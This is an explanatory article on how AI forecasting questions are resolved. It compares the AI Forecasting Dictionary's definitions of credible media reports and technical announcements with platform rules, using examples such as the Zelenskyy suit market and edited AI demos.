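# Credible technical announcements and credible media reports in AI forecasting

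## How forecasting questions about AI are settled

In AI forecasting, a *credible media report* is a news article in which a trusted outlet itself vouches that an event happened. A *credible technical announcement* is a claim by researchers or developers that is backed up, for example by sample outputs or peer review. Both terms come from the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a set of definitions that Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber published in 2019 for people who write and answer questions about the future of AI. On forecasting websites, people assign probabilities to future events and later receive a score or a payout. Someone must first decide what happened, and the first report of an AI achievement often comes from the company that wants credit for it.

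In an invented case, forecasters must answer the question "Will a robot cook a three-course meal in a kitchen it has never been in, without human help, before January 1, 2028?" On December 20, 2027, a lab writes on its blog that its robot did this on December 12. The post includes a two-minute video with several cuts. Two newspapers run the story that evening, both with the words "the company says". No reporter was in the kitchen. Whoever settles the question must decide whether the answer is Yes.

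The *resolver* is the person, council or voting system that decides how a question comes out, based on written conditions called the *resolution criteria*. These criteria should include an *evidence rule*, which specifies which documents or sources count as proof. A developer's own announcement is enough for a Yes if the rule accepts it, but if a news outlet has to confirm the claim independently, the resolver has no qualifying evidence until one does.

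### The platforms and their resolvers

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users, combines them into a community forecast and scores each user after the question resolves. Its users don't trade, and according to Metaculus' *FAQ* only its administrators can resolve a question. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Anyone can create a market there, and under the rules in Manifold's *FAQ* the creator resolves it using their own judgement, though moderators overturn the result in exceptional circumstances. Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade with cryptocurrency, and holders of a separate crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. Kalshi is an American exchange where people make the same sort of bet in dollars, and a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, supervises it.

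Much of the advice for question writers concerns the event itself. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a good test for that part of the job, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question with certainty. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because people with perfect knowledge of the future would still disagree about what "decline" means. The kitchen question does fairly well, though people could disagree about what counts as a course or as help.

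But real resolvers can't observe the event themselves, and must rely on documents with little time to review them. In the 2024 version of the same guidelines, Metaculus rejected any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question was important enough to justify the effort. That isn't enough time to investigate a robot, so a question can easily pass the clairvoyance test and still leave its resolver unable to settle it if the writer never specified which sources to trust.

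A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can end in four ways:

- Yes, if events met the criteria.
- No, if the criteria have conclusively failed.
- Ambiguous, if the facts themselves remain unclear.
- Annulled, if the facts are clear but the question turns out to be defective.

Forecasters receive no score for the last two outcomes. Questions about a quantity or a date resolve to a particular value, or to "outside the range" if the true value lies beyond the question's limits. On Manifold, a creator can also resolve a market to a percentage between Yes and No, and moderators can cancel a market, which returns everyone's mana.

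### Which date counts

Suppose that in February 2028 the lab releases the uncut footage, and a newspaper finds the family who lent their kitchen and ate the meal. The robot cooked the meal before the deadline, though the evidence arrived after it. On Metaculus, a question about when something will happen resolves to the date on which events met the criteria, even if the staff have to wait for conclusive evidence before deciding. "When will a robot cook such a meal?" therefore resolves to December 12, 2027, and the yes-or-no version resolves to Yes.

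GJ Open, a forecasting site that grew out of a research programme called the Good Judgment Project, has the same policy. As GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explain, its staff generally close questions by when events occurred, whatever the date of the news coverage. Sometimes that means backdating the close, and then only forecasts up to the day before the event count. (Otherwise anyone who read the newspaper in February could collect easy points.)

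A question writer can override this, perhaps unintentionally. If the criteria read "Yes if a major newspaper reports before January 1, 2028 that a robot has cooked such a meal", publication by that date is one of the conditions, and the February article comes too late. The question resolves No, even though nobody by then doubts that the robot cooked the meal.

The meaning of "before" varies between forecasting sites. On Metaculus, "before December 31" ends at the first moment of December 31 in Coordinated Universal Time. In a worked example with the same wording, GJ Open sets the deadline at the last second of December 31 in Pacific Time, about 32 hours later. When a source gives only a day or a month, Metaculus uses the midpoint by default, so it treats an event reported as "in January" as having happened on January 15.

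### The documents a resolver has

The lab's blog post is usually the first of these documents to appear and the least checked by outsiders. The company wrote it, chose the footage, and benefits if people believe it. The post may still be true, since companies do announce real achievements this way. For a while, it may also be the only document available.

A preprint is a research paper that its authors put online before any journal has reviewed it. This is the normal way to publish in AI. A preprint usually contains methods and measurements that outsiders can check, but its being online is little evidence that anyone has done so. In peer review, other researchers, called referees, read the manuscript and can ask for changes or recommend rejection. They seldom rerun the experiment, and the process takes months, which is too long for a question that closes in two weeks.

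Demonstrations can also serve as evidence, whether they are videos, public trials or versions of the system that strangers can use. Their value depends almost entirely on who controlled the conditions. If a two-minute video of a robot cooking has cuts, a person could have helped it between shots. Such help is much harder to give when visitors choose the kitchen and bring the ingredients.

A news report that a robot cooked a meal may be based on what the reporter saw or on a press release. The two kinds of report can look much the same in search results, and a hurried resolver may well count both as "media coverage".

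### What a resolution is worth

The default evidence rules of two platforms show how the kitchen question could resolve Yes or No. GJ Open generally relies on credible media reporting and gives Reuters, the BBC and AP as examples. Metaculus has a broader stock definition of "credible source" that question writers can invoke. It covers journalism, academic work, and information that an authoritative source with specific knowledge of the subject has posted publicly, provided no significant controversy surrounds it. The lab certainly has specific knowledge of its own robot, but forecasters could dispute whether it is an authority on its own success. A resolver who accepts the lab's word would answer Yes, while one who waits for Reuters to confirm the result and never sees such a report would answer No.

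For forecasters the difference is large. On Metaculus, the baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. The formula for a yes-or-no question, as printed in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is

100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred. A forecast of 50% earns zero either way. Someone who said 90% Yes gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 if the answer is Yes. Since log₂ 0.9 is about −0.15, the score is about +85. If the answer is No, the actual outcome had only 0.1, log₂ 0.1 is about −3.32, and the score is about −232. For comparison, the median baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +17 as of November 2023, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster would need about fourteen median results to earn back that one loss.

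These figures assume the forecast stood from the question's opening to its scheduled close. Metaculus averages scores over time, and if a question resolves early, it scores the remaining time as zero. Someone who held 90% from the first day gets only about +42 if the answer becomes Yes halfway through, so the date the resolver chooses also affects the score.

In a prediction market, forecasters instead stake what they spend on shares. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, compares these markets to stock markets for beliefs about future events. A typical share pays one dollar (on Manifold, one unit of mana) if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. A trader who buys at 60 cents therefore gains 40 cents if the answer is Yes and loses 60 if it is No. The table compares the two systems, assuming that the share price equals the forecast and that there are no trading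 fees.

| Forecast of Yes, or share price | Baseline score if Yes | Baseline score if No | Result per share if Yes | Result per share if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +20 cents | −80 cents |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +10 cents | −90 cents |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | +1 cent | −99 cents |

If a verdict changes from Yes to No, the holder of a Yes share loses exactly one dollar, whatever the share's price was. Under the baseline score, the loss depends on confidence, so a forecaster who gave Yes 60% loses 58 points and one who gave it 90% loses 317. In a market, the money also moves to the traders who hold No shares, so both groups have a reason to press their reading of the evidence on the resolver.

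Forecasters can anticipate that an event might happen without enough evidence to resolve the question Yes, and they lower their forecasts accordingly. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the robot will cook the meal in time, but thinks that even if it does, there is only a 70% chance that the available documents will satisfy the evidence rule. Ignoring the chance of a mistaken Yes, the probability of a Yes resolution is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Forecasting 63% gives an expected baseline score of about +5, while forecasting 90%, the person's actual estimate for the robot, gives about −32. A sensible forecaster therefore enters 63%, and a reader who takes that as the chance that the robot will cook the meal will underestimate the forecaster's confidence in the robot. GJ Open acknowledges that its forecasters have to allow for the likelihood that the press will report an event at all.

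### The AI Forecasting Dictionary

A careful writer could settle most of this in advance for each question, but that is slow work, and Lagerros and Goldhaber thought people were repeating far too much of it. They made the Dictionary at their company, Parallel, with users of Metaculus AI, a Metaculus site for AI questions. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative provided funding. David Manheim then worked on developing the Dictionary further.

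Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) argues that anyone who wants to model the future of AI will have to forecast a lot of questions. Forecasters must operationalise each one, which means making a vague question specific enough to tie it to events in the world. Separate groups were doing this on their own, and it took them a great deal of time. If they shared definitions, the next question would be easy to write and quick to understand.

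Shared definitions could also let question writers reuse fixes for past mistakes. Lagerros and Goldhaber imagined the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" and a financial crisis in which the US government takes over General Motors. Because General Motors has a research division for self-driving cars, the answer might be Yes on a literal reading, and forecasters would have learned nothing about governments and AI. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and by that comparison Parallel was offering a set of standard clauses.

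Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* lists 24 terms. Most entries have a definition followed by examples and non-examples, and the non-examples are often the most useful part because they make the limits of the definition much clearer. An "adversarial example", for instance, is an input altered too slightly for humans to notice, but in a way that makes a system misclassify it. One example is a transparent sticker with a few pixels on it that someone puts on a road sign, causing a Tesla to crash. A political sticker that causes the same crash is a non-example, even if someone put it there on purpose, and so is removing the sign. The entries for "credible media report" and "credible technical announcement" follow the same format.

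Parallel's definitions only had to capture some natural category well enough for forecasting. Parallel did not present them as the meanings AI researchers agree on.

Definitions improve over time, so a question needs to specify which version applies if they change after people have made their forecasts. Parallel's *Guidelines* use version numbers for this, as software does. Each release of the Dictionary has a three-part number, and a question writer adds a tag such as `[ai-dict-v0.3.0]` to use the definitions in that release. A writer who wants to depart from the Dictionary's sense of a word marks it with a caret, as in "human-level^". A writer can also use a bare `[ai-dict]` tag, which refers to the latest stable release, and the forecaster then accepts the risk that the terms will change. However, Parallel describes version 0.3.0, the latest release, as not yet stable, so the bare tag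 doesn't seem to refer to any release.

The Dictionary never got beyond this beta stage. Parallel's *Open Problems* describes the work as still in its early stages and leaves some basic questions open. The makers had not decided, for example, how to handle "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They considered numbering its rival definitions, choosing one, arranging them in a tree, or dropping the word in favour of narrower terms. They also wondered whether a term could take adjustable settings, like a function in a program. A question might then ask for machine intelligence that outperforms the median employee in 95% of occupations, after at most 6 months of training and at up to 10,000 times the cost, and each of those numbers could be changed.

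Few, if any, later questions seem to have adopted the Dictionary's wording. Parallel left room in each entry for a list of forecasting questions that use the term, but no entry in version 0.3.0 has one. The phrase "credible technical announcement" is hard to find in questions outside the Dictionary, though a thorough search might turn up a few. Even one of Parallel's own questions, about a neural network's score on high-school mathematics, referred only to "a credible report". *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has its own section of recurring terms, which is the duplication Lagerros and Goldhaber had hoped to end. Their distinction between an outlet that vouches for an event and a developer who claims one is still useful, because a resolver with only the lab's blog post and two "the company says" articles has to decide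 whether the articles confirm the event or just repeat the claim.

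## What counts as a credible media report

The AI Forecasting Dictionary defines a credible media report as a news article in which an outlet "widely viewed as a credible source" attests that something happened. A note under the definition excludes articles that only announce what a researcher or company claims, though Parallel adds that these might still count as credible technical announcements. Neither of the two "the company says" articles about the robot's dinner is therefore a credible media report.

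### The outlet and the article

Parallel gives CNN, Fox News and the New York Times as examples but offers no test for other outlets. Plenty of Americans distrust at least one of those three, so "widely viewed as credible" presumably doesn't require everyone's trust. A specialist site that covers only AI is harder to classify. Its reporters may understand a new model far better than CNN's do, but few people outside the field have heard of it. Read literally, the standard could exclude such a site, because "widely viewed as credible" describes an outlet's reputation more than its competence in a subject.

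The outlet must also publish a news article. Parallel's non-examples are personal and corporate blog posts and preprints that claim results, so the robot company's own post fails however good its video is. Opinion columns, sponsored posts and press releases that a newspaper runs unedited arguably fail too. The Dictionary has no entry for these, but republishing a press release isn't reporting. An entry in a newspaper's live blog probably counts, since a reporter writes it under the outlet's name and editors can correct it.

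### Attesting and relaying

An outlet *attests* when it tells its readers that X happened. It *relays* when it tells them only that someone claims X.

Parallel's clearest example of attesting is CNN's report that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. They played on camera in Seoul in March 2016, and a reporter could count the wins without understanding neural networks, so this report is easier to classify than most AI news.

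An article headed "Company says its model solved X" relays the company's claim. The newspaper vouches that the company made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Such an article may not fit any category in the Dictionary. Parallel's note suggests that it might be a technical announcement, but the entry for that term excludes claims that a system's authors or designers make in the media. A resolver would have to find the company's original post and judge that instead.

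Headlines are often stronger than the articles beneath them. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AI had reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Semafor's headline said the company's AI had reached a milestone, but the article relayed the silver-medal score with the attribution "the company said on Thursday". Scientific American's headline, *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024), gave the result with no attribution. A resolver who skimmed the search results would probably count both articles as confirmation.

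To judge whether a reporter checked a result, it's more useful to look for a sentence explaining how the reporter knows it than to see whether the result is attributed to someone. A reporter who did check may leave in "the company said" from habit, and one who checked nothing can drop it to save space. Nothing in Parallel's definition requires the outlet to do its own checking.

Suppose the robot company invites one reporter to a private demonstration, and she watches the robot make soup, a main course and a dessert in a rented flat. She can confirm that she saw the robot make the meal, but the forecasting question also required an unfamiliar kitchen and no human help. Unless she looked into it, she is relying on the company for the claims that the robot had never been in that flat and that nobody was steering it from the next room. Her article is therefore firsthand evidence for only part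 of what a Yes requires. She could vouch for much more if she had picked the flat herself that morning.

An outlet may quote one outside expert, such as a mathematician who had no part in the work and thinks the proof is correct. Strictly speaking, the outlet is still relaying a claim, and Parallel's note covers claims by any "researcher". But Parallel probably didn't have this case in mind, since its non-examples mostly concern people describing their own results. Reporters cover almost every technical subject by asking experts, so excluding such reports would leave very few media reports about mathematics. The expert's opinion counts as a check if they spent a week reading the proof closely, but not if they only glanced at the abstract before the reporter called. If the outlet then says in its own voice that the problem is solved, it is attesting to the result, and its article is about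 as reliable as the expert's reading.

### Why resolvers ask for press reports

The main argument for using newspapers despite these complications is that they are outside the company. A newspaper gains little from the robot's success, and if it reports a dinner that never took place, it has to print a correction and loses some of its readers' trust.

Press reports are also easy to use. Even a hurried resolver can read two articles and decide whether they report the event, and forecasters who disagree can check the same articles. Press reports work particularly well for public events, such as a match, a product launch or a court ruling.

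If a question accepts only credible media reports, some true results won't count. Most technical achievements never reach CNN, so the question may resolve to No because editors didn't find the subject interesting enough to cover.

### Metaculus' broader definition

Metaculus' standard definition of a "credible source" would admit more of these results because it includes academic work and informed public posts. It also seems to treat journalism as a single category, whereas Parallel distinguishes articles that attest to a claim from articles that relay one.

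Parallel has no equivalent of Metaculus' exception for information under significant controversy. If the New York Times reports that a robot cooked a dinner and CNN reports that a human chef cooked it, both are still credible media reports in the Dictionary's sense, and a resolver has no guidance for choosing between them. Metaculus can resolve such a question as Ambiguous, since it lists conflicting or unclear media reports among its reasons for doing so.

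Metaculus also has a rule about reports that share an origin, although it wrote the rule for users who log predictions made by public figures. When several news sources report the same prediction and all of them got it from one place, Metaculus prefers the original. A resolver who applied this rule to the kitchen question would trace both newspaper reports back to the company's blog post, and would at least see that there was only one source.

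### Polymarket's "consensus of credible reporting"

Many markets on Polymarket resolve according to "a consensus of credible reporting". The company's general documentation does little to explain the phrase. It refers traders to each market's page, where the rules specify the resolution source and end date and cover edge cases. The rules take priority over the market's title, and if something unforeseen happens, the company may add a clarification under "Additional context".

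The fullest explanation comes from PolymarketGuide, a self-described "independent knowledge base" with no apparent author. Its advice is therefore not binding and is best read as one account of how experienced users interpret the phrase. Their interpretation matters because holders of the UMA token vote on disputed markets.

According to PolymarketGuide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting*, a consensus requires several reputable outlets to have confirmed the event independently. Articles that all cite one CNN report and add no sourcing of their own aren't a consensus. Reports of a rumour or an expected event don't count either. For a market on whether two parties signed a deal, the articles must confirm that they signed it. Silence from the better outlets doesn't count as agreement.

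News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), which supply stories to other outlets, are an exception. One agency report may be enough if it is clear, direct and free of speculation, and no other credible source contradicts it. Some markets on wars, ceasefires and diplomacy instead require a "wide" or "overwhelming" consensus.

PolymarketGuide recommends using published ratings to decide which outlets are reputable, and its *Evaluating Source Credibility* explains two of them. The Ad Fontes Media Bias Chart plots outlets by reliability vertically and political leaning horizontally, so the most trusted sit near the top and centre. Media Bias/Fact Check profiles each outlet and rates its factual accuracy, giving AP "very high". PolymarketGuide also favours agreement across the political spectrum, for example between the New York Times, Reuters and Fox News. A claim reported only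 by Fox News and other right-leaning outlets would fail this test, but Parallel would accept a single Fox News article attesting to the event.

The ratings are useful for settling whether an outlet is a serious newspaper (PolymarketGuide doesn't consider the Daily Mail one), but they are much less helpful for AI. A high general accuracy score is weak evidence that an outlet's reporters can tell whether a benchmark result is sound. Agreement between left- and right-leaning outlets guards against political slant, but slant is seldom the main worry when a company announces a mathematical proof, and the New York Times and Fox News can both rely on the same press release.

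### The Zelenskyy suit market

Even extensive coverage may fail to settle a question if the question's key word is vague. In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reported that the market would resolve to Yes if photographs or video from May 22 to June 30 showed him in one. The resolution source was a consensus of credible reporting.

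On June 24 Zelenskyy appeared at a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt instead of his usual military-style clothes. Several major outlets called the outfit a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* noted that a community-run Polymarket account did too. But Polymarket stated on July 1 that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

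Both sides had seen the pictures, but they disagreed partly about what counts as a suit and partly about what the rule meant. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community whom DL News quoted, argued that the criteria depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not on traders' own opinions of it. He thought the evidence that the media believed this was overwhelming. Traders on the other side looked at the garment itself and objected that the jacket was too stylised.

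In the last of three votes, about 93% of the token holders' voting power went to No, and the market closed on July 8 after $242 million in trading, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*. PolymarketGuide defends the outcome by arguing that the reporting was inconsistent. The New York Times had used "suit" in one article and "suit jacket" in another, and some articles with "suit" in the headline described only a jacket and shirt in the text.

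That point about headlines is reasonable, but PolymarketGuide also objects that nobody had shown Zelenskyy in a "full three-piece suit", and the rule as Omelchenko describes it doesn't mention three pieces. Precedent may have influenced the decision more than press coverage did. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the token holders had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

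Reporters may not distinguish a suit from a suit jacket, because their readers usually haven't bet on the difference. They are likely to use "autonomous", "solved" and "human-level" just as loosely. If a question depends on one of these words, the question writer has to define it, because news reports won't have used it consistently.

### How much a second report adds

PolymarketGuide's insistence on independent corroboration has a simple mathematical basis. A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more often a report of this kind appears when the event has happened than when it hasn't. To update a probability, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

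odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

To illustrate, suppose a resolver initially gives the robot dinner a 5% chance of having happened, or odds of 1 to 19. One newspaper then reports that it did, and such a report is ten times as likely if the dinner happened as if it didn't. The odds rise to 10 to 19, or about 34%.

| What the resolver has read | Odds | Probability |
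|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Ten copies of that report | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| One report, and a second that partly relies on it (ratio 3) | 30 to 19 | 61% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |

The ten copies add nothing because the other papers would have copied the first report whether or not it was true. (In practice an editor's decision to run the story may show some confidence in the original, so the true figure could be slightly above 34%.)

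Reports can also lack independence when no reporter has copied another. For example, a reporter might confirm true claims 90% of the time and false ones 9% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 10. Two such reporters who investigate separately will both confirm a true claim 81% of the time and a false one 0.81% of the time, so their combined ratio is 100. But if they attend the same staged demonstration, and whatever fools one also fools the other, they will both confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 9% of the time. The ratio is still 10, so the second report adds no more evidence than a copy would, even if both are honest eyewitness accounts.

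The exception for news agencies makes sense only if the agencies are unusually reliable. When fifty newspapers print an AP story, only AP did the reporting. For a single agency report to raise the probability of the robot dinner from 5% to 84%, its ratio would have to be 100. If the agency confirmed true claims as often as our ordinary newspaper, it would have to be fooled a tenth as often. That is believable when AP reports that a president has signed a bill, but less so when it reports a claim about a neural network, unless AP found someone to test the claim.

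How much evidence a resolver needs also depends on the starting probability. If the resolver had initially thought the dinner 50% likely, one ordinary report would have been enough to raise that to 91%. A question about a routine product release can reasonably resolve on a single article, but a claim that would have astonished people in the field a month earlier needs more support.

### What reporters can check

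A general reporter can watch a match or confirm that a product is on sale, but few newsrooms have the skills and equipment to check a proof or rerun a benchmark. Specialists notice different things, sometimes within minutes. Wieser (2024) posted the silver-medal result in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, an online discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean, at 15:31 on the day of the announcement. Three minutes later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal if it had needed three days for one of the problems.

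Semafor's reporter told readers that the AI had missed the competition's time limit. General reporters can pass on a limitation that the company has disclosed, but they are much less likely to discover one it left out, so a dozen accurate articles may all omit the same flaw.

Before the official announcement of the Olympiad result, someone also seems to have published, and then withdrawn, an online article reporting that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level. The clearest surviving trace may be a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The commenter called the article "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking" (an embargo is an agreement to hold a story until a set time) and didn't name the outlet. On July 25, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) confirmed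 what the article had reported.

The commenter's two explanations would have supported opposite conclusions for someone resolving a question about a silver medal in the meantime. If the editors had withdrawn the article because they found a mistake, it was worthless as evidence, but if they had broken an embargo, the withdrawal was a reason to believe it, since companies don't place embargoes on results they don't have. Parallel gives no instruction about withdrawn articles. Waiting was the sensible choice, and in this case it would have done little harm.

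### Pressure on reporters

When a market depends on press reports, traders have a reason to try to change them. On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, the Times of Israel's military correspondent reported in a minor item on the paper's live blog that a missile had hit open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh. Rescue services had found no casualties, and video showed a large explosion.

*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel on that date, with more than $14 million wagered. Missiles that Israel intercepted didn't count, even if the debris landed on Israeli soil. Strangers began writing to Fabian, insisting that only fragments had fallen and asking for a correction. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. Another journalist's acquaintance,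 who admitted betting on the market, offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the text.

The messages then turned into threats. One man wrote that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. He gave details of Fabian's parents and siblings, and set deadlines down to the minute. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the threats had frightened him enough to consider revising it. Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. When Protos published *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, the market had twice come out as Yes and was awaiting a final vote.

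A rule that requires several independent reports should offer some protection, since a trader would have to corrupt more than one reporter. But Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. The rule also offers less protection when the other outlets have copied the first. One of the men who wrote to Fabian complained that the Economic Times, an Indian business site, was already citing Fabian, and wanted the original changed before what he called the mistake spread. The reporter who watched the robot cook in the rented flat would be in a weaker position than Fabian, because there were no rescue services or bystanders with cameras at the dinner, and the whole market could depend on her article.

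## What counts as a credible technical announcement

If no reporter saw the robot cook, the resolver still has the lab's own post. The AI Forecasting Dictionary accepts such a post as a credible technical announcement when it comes with the right kind of support. Parallel lists three ways for a document to qualify, and any one of them is enough (the letters are for the formula below):

- A blog post that at least one of the researchers helped to write (B), or a preprint on arXiv or a similar site (P), along with sample outputs or a demo version of the system (O), or credible media reports of the system operating (M).
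- A peer-reviewed paper in a well-known journal (J), even without outputs, demos or media reports.
- A second-hand report from a trusted academic or technical source (S) that provides at least as much information as "the median acceptable blog post" (I).

In Parallel's example, an arXiv preprint announcing AlphaGo would qualify together with media reports of the program's wins against strong players. (Google DeepMind actually announced AlphaGo in *Nature*, so the real paper would have qualified on peer review alone.) A preprint announcing cold fusion, a supposed room-temperature nuclear fusion that most physicists reject, would not qualify.

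### The definition as a formula

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the most natural reading of the definition is

((B ∨ P) ∧ (O ∨ M)) ∨ J ∨ (S ∧ I)

But "along with" might apply only to preprints, which come right before it in the sentence. The formula then becomes

B ∨ (P ∧ (O ∨ M)) ∨ J ∨ (S ∧ I)

The two formulas give different answers only for a researcher's blog post with no outputs, demo, press coverage, journal paper or second-hand report to support it. The second formula accepts such a post, so the cold-fusion researchers could qualify by pasting their preprint into a blog, which can't have been the intent. The rest of the entry also supports the first formula. Parallel counts journal papers "even without outputs, demos, or media reports", which suggests that other documents need them, and the phrase "acceptable blog post" implies that some researchers' posts are unacceptable. A resolver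 should therefore ask for support in both cases.

The word "median" is harder to apply. To find the median acceptable blog post, someone would have to collect all the acceptable ones and rank them by how much information they contain, and nobody seems to have done this. A resolver could instead check whether the report describes the system, task and result in some detail, and includes or links to outputs.

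Neither formula includes the condition that the outputs show what the post claims. Parallel may have thought this too obvious to write down, but the omission matters in several of the cases below.

### News articles that relay a claim

Parallel's two entries still need to be reconciled on articles that only relay a company's claim. In one, such a claim is "potentially" a technical announcement, while the other lists "claims in media by the authors or designers" as a non-example.

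The provision for second-hand reports reconciles them fairly well. If CNN quotes the lab's chief engineer as saying the robot cooked dinner, the quote doesn't qualify, because the article contains little information and CNN isn't a technical source. A long article in a specialist magazine might qualify. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), for instance, covers an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It names the branch of mathematics the model drew on and quotes two mathematicians who assessed the proof. On this reading, "potentially" means "if the source is a trusted technical one and gives enough detail". But Parallel never explains it this way, and a strict resolver could decide that the non-example takes priority.

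A weakness of this solution is that the provision measures how much information a report contains, not how much of it the writer checked. A specialist site that rewrites a detailed press release may provide as much information as a good blog post without adding any evidence.

Press coverage can also make the definition circular. Suppose a reporter who has read only the lab's post writes, without attribution, that a robot has cooked a three-course meal. The resolver needs media reports to support the post, so they count the article and the post qualifies, even though the article adds no evidence about the robot. If the reporter had included the words "the company says", the article would have been a relay and the post would not have qualified.

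Parallel's wording requires the media reports to be about the system's operation, so the resolver should ignore any coverage based on the announcement it is meant to support. The journalists in Seoul could report on AlphaGo's operation because they watched it play, but a journalist who has only read a blog post can report only what the post says.

### Documents that are hard to classify

Companies often publish results under the company's name alone. Read literally, the definition excludes these posts, even if they include plenty of outputs, because no researcher appears as a co-author. Requiring a name makes some sense, since researchers know how their team did the work and risk their reputations if the account is false. But the paper with the unit distance result listed only "OpenAI" as its author, as Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI released it on May 20, 2026, with a blog post and a companion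 paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. The result qualifies despite the missing names because the companion paper is a second-hand report from trusted academics and contains far more information than an ordinary blog post.

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. It often has no named authors, and it isn't quite a blog post or a preprint unless the developer uploads it to arXiv, so whether the same text counts as a credible technical announcement could depend on where the developer publishes it. Public access to the model matters more, because it gives people a demo version of the system and lets them test many of the card's claims. They can't test claims about a version that the developer keeps internal, and the unit distance proof came from an internal model.

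Parallel doesn't say whether a researcher's thread on X counts as a blog post. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced in a post there that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) cites that post as the source. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A reader can check a counterexample by confirming that the determinant meets this condition and that the map sends two different points to the same place. A post that gives the polynomials and the two points is enough to prove the conjecture false, and it would be silly to reject it for being on X. A question about whether an AI found the counterexample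 would need more evidence, because the polynomials don't show who found them.

Most threads don't come with evidence like that, and their authors can delete them. Parallel asks contributors to the Dictionary to link to copies in the Internet Archive where possible, so people can still see what forecasters saw. Resolvers who rely on a thread should do the same.

A preprint that offers only a table of scores doesn't meet the definition, because readers can't see the answers that were graded, unless outsiders can use the system or reporters have watched it work. Sample outputs are also limited as evidence because the announcer chooses them. In early 2026 the prominent mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely get published while successes go viral. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported his warning, along with a success rate of one to two percent from a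 new database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One correct proof is enough to answer whether an AI has ever solved such a problem, but a question about how reliably AI solves them requires the failures as well.

The Dictionary's oddest omission is conference papers. It mentions only journals, where researchers in most sciences publish their main results, but AI researchers publish theirs mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have their own peer review. Taken literally, the Dictionary gives a paper at the field's leading conference no credit for passing review, while a paper in a well-known journal needs no other support. By contrast, when arXiv began requiring proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science in October 2025, it accepted proof from either a journal or a conference, according to Singh (2025).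 The omission does limited harm in practice, because most conference papers are also on arXiv and many come with code or sample outputs, so they qualify as supported preprints.

### Edited and misleading demos

A "demo version of the system" most naturally means something outsiders can operate. A video is at best an example of the system's outputs, and one that the company has chosen and edited. Suppose a lab posts a two-minute video of its robot cooking. If one of the lab's engineers signs the post and the resolver accepts the video as a sample output, the post counts as a credible technical announcement, even though nobody outside the lab has seen the robot cook in person.

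A well-known example of the danger is a December 2023 video from Google in which its Gemini model seemed to chat in real time with a person who was drawing and doing tricks in front of a camera. The video's description disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. Google later told reporters that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and written prompts. The model did produce answers like the ones in the video, but viewers would have been wrong to conclude that it could follow live speech and moving images. The video could have led a question about real-time conversation to resolve incorrectly to Yes, though it would have been adequate evidence for a question about recognising a drawing of a duck.

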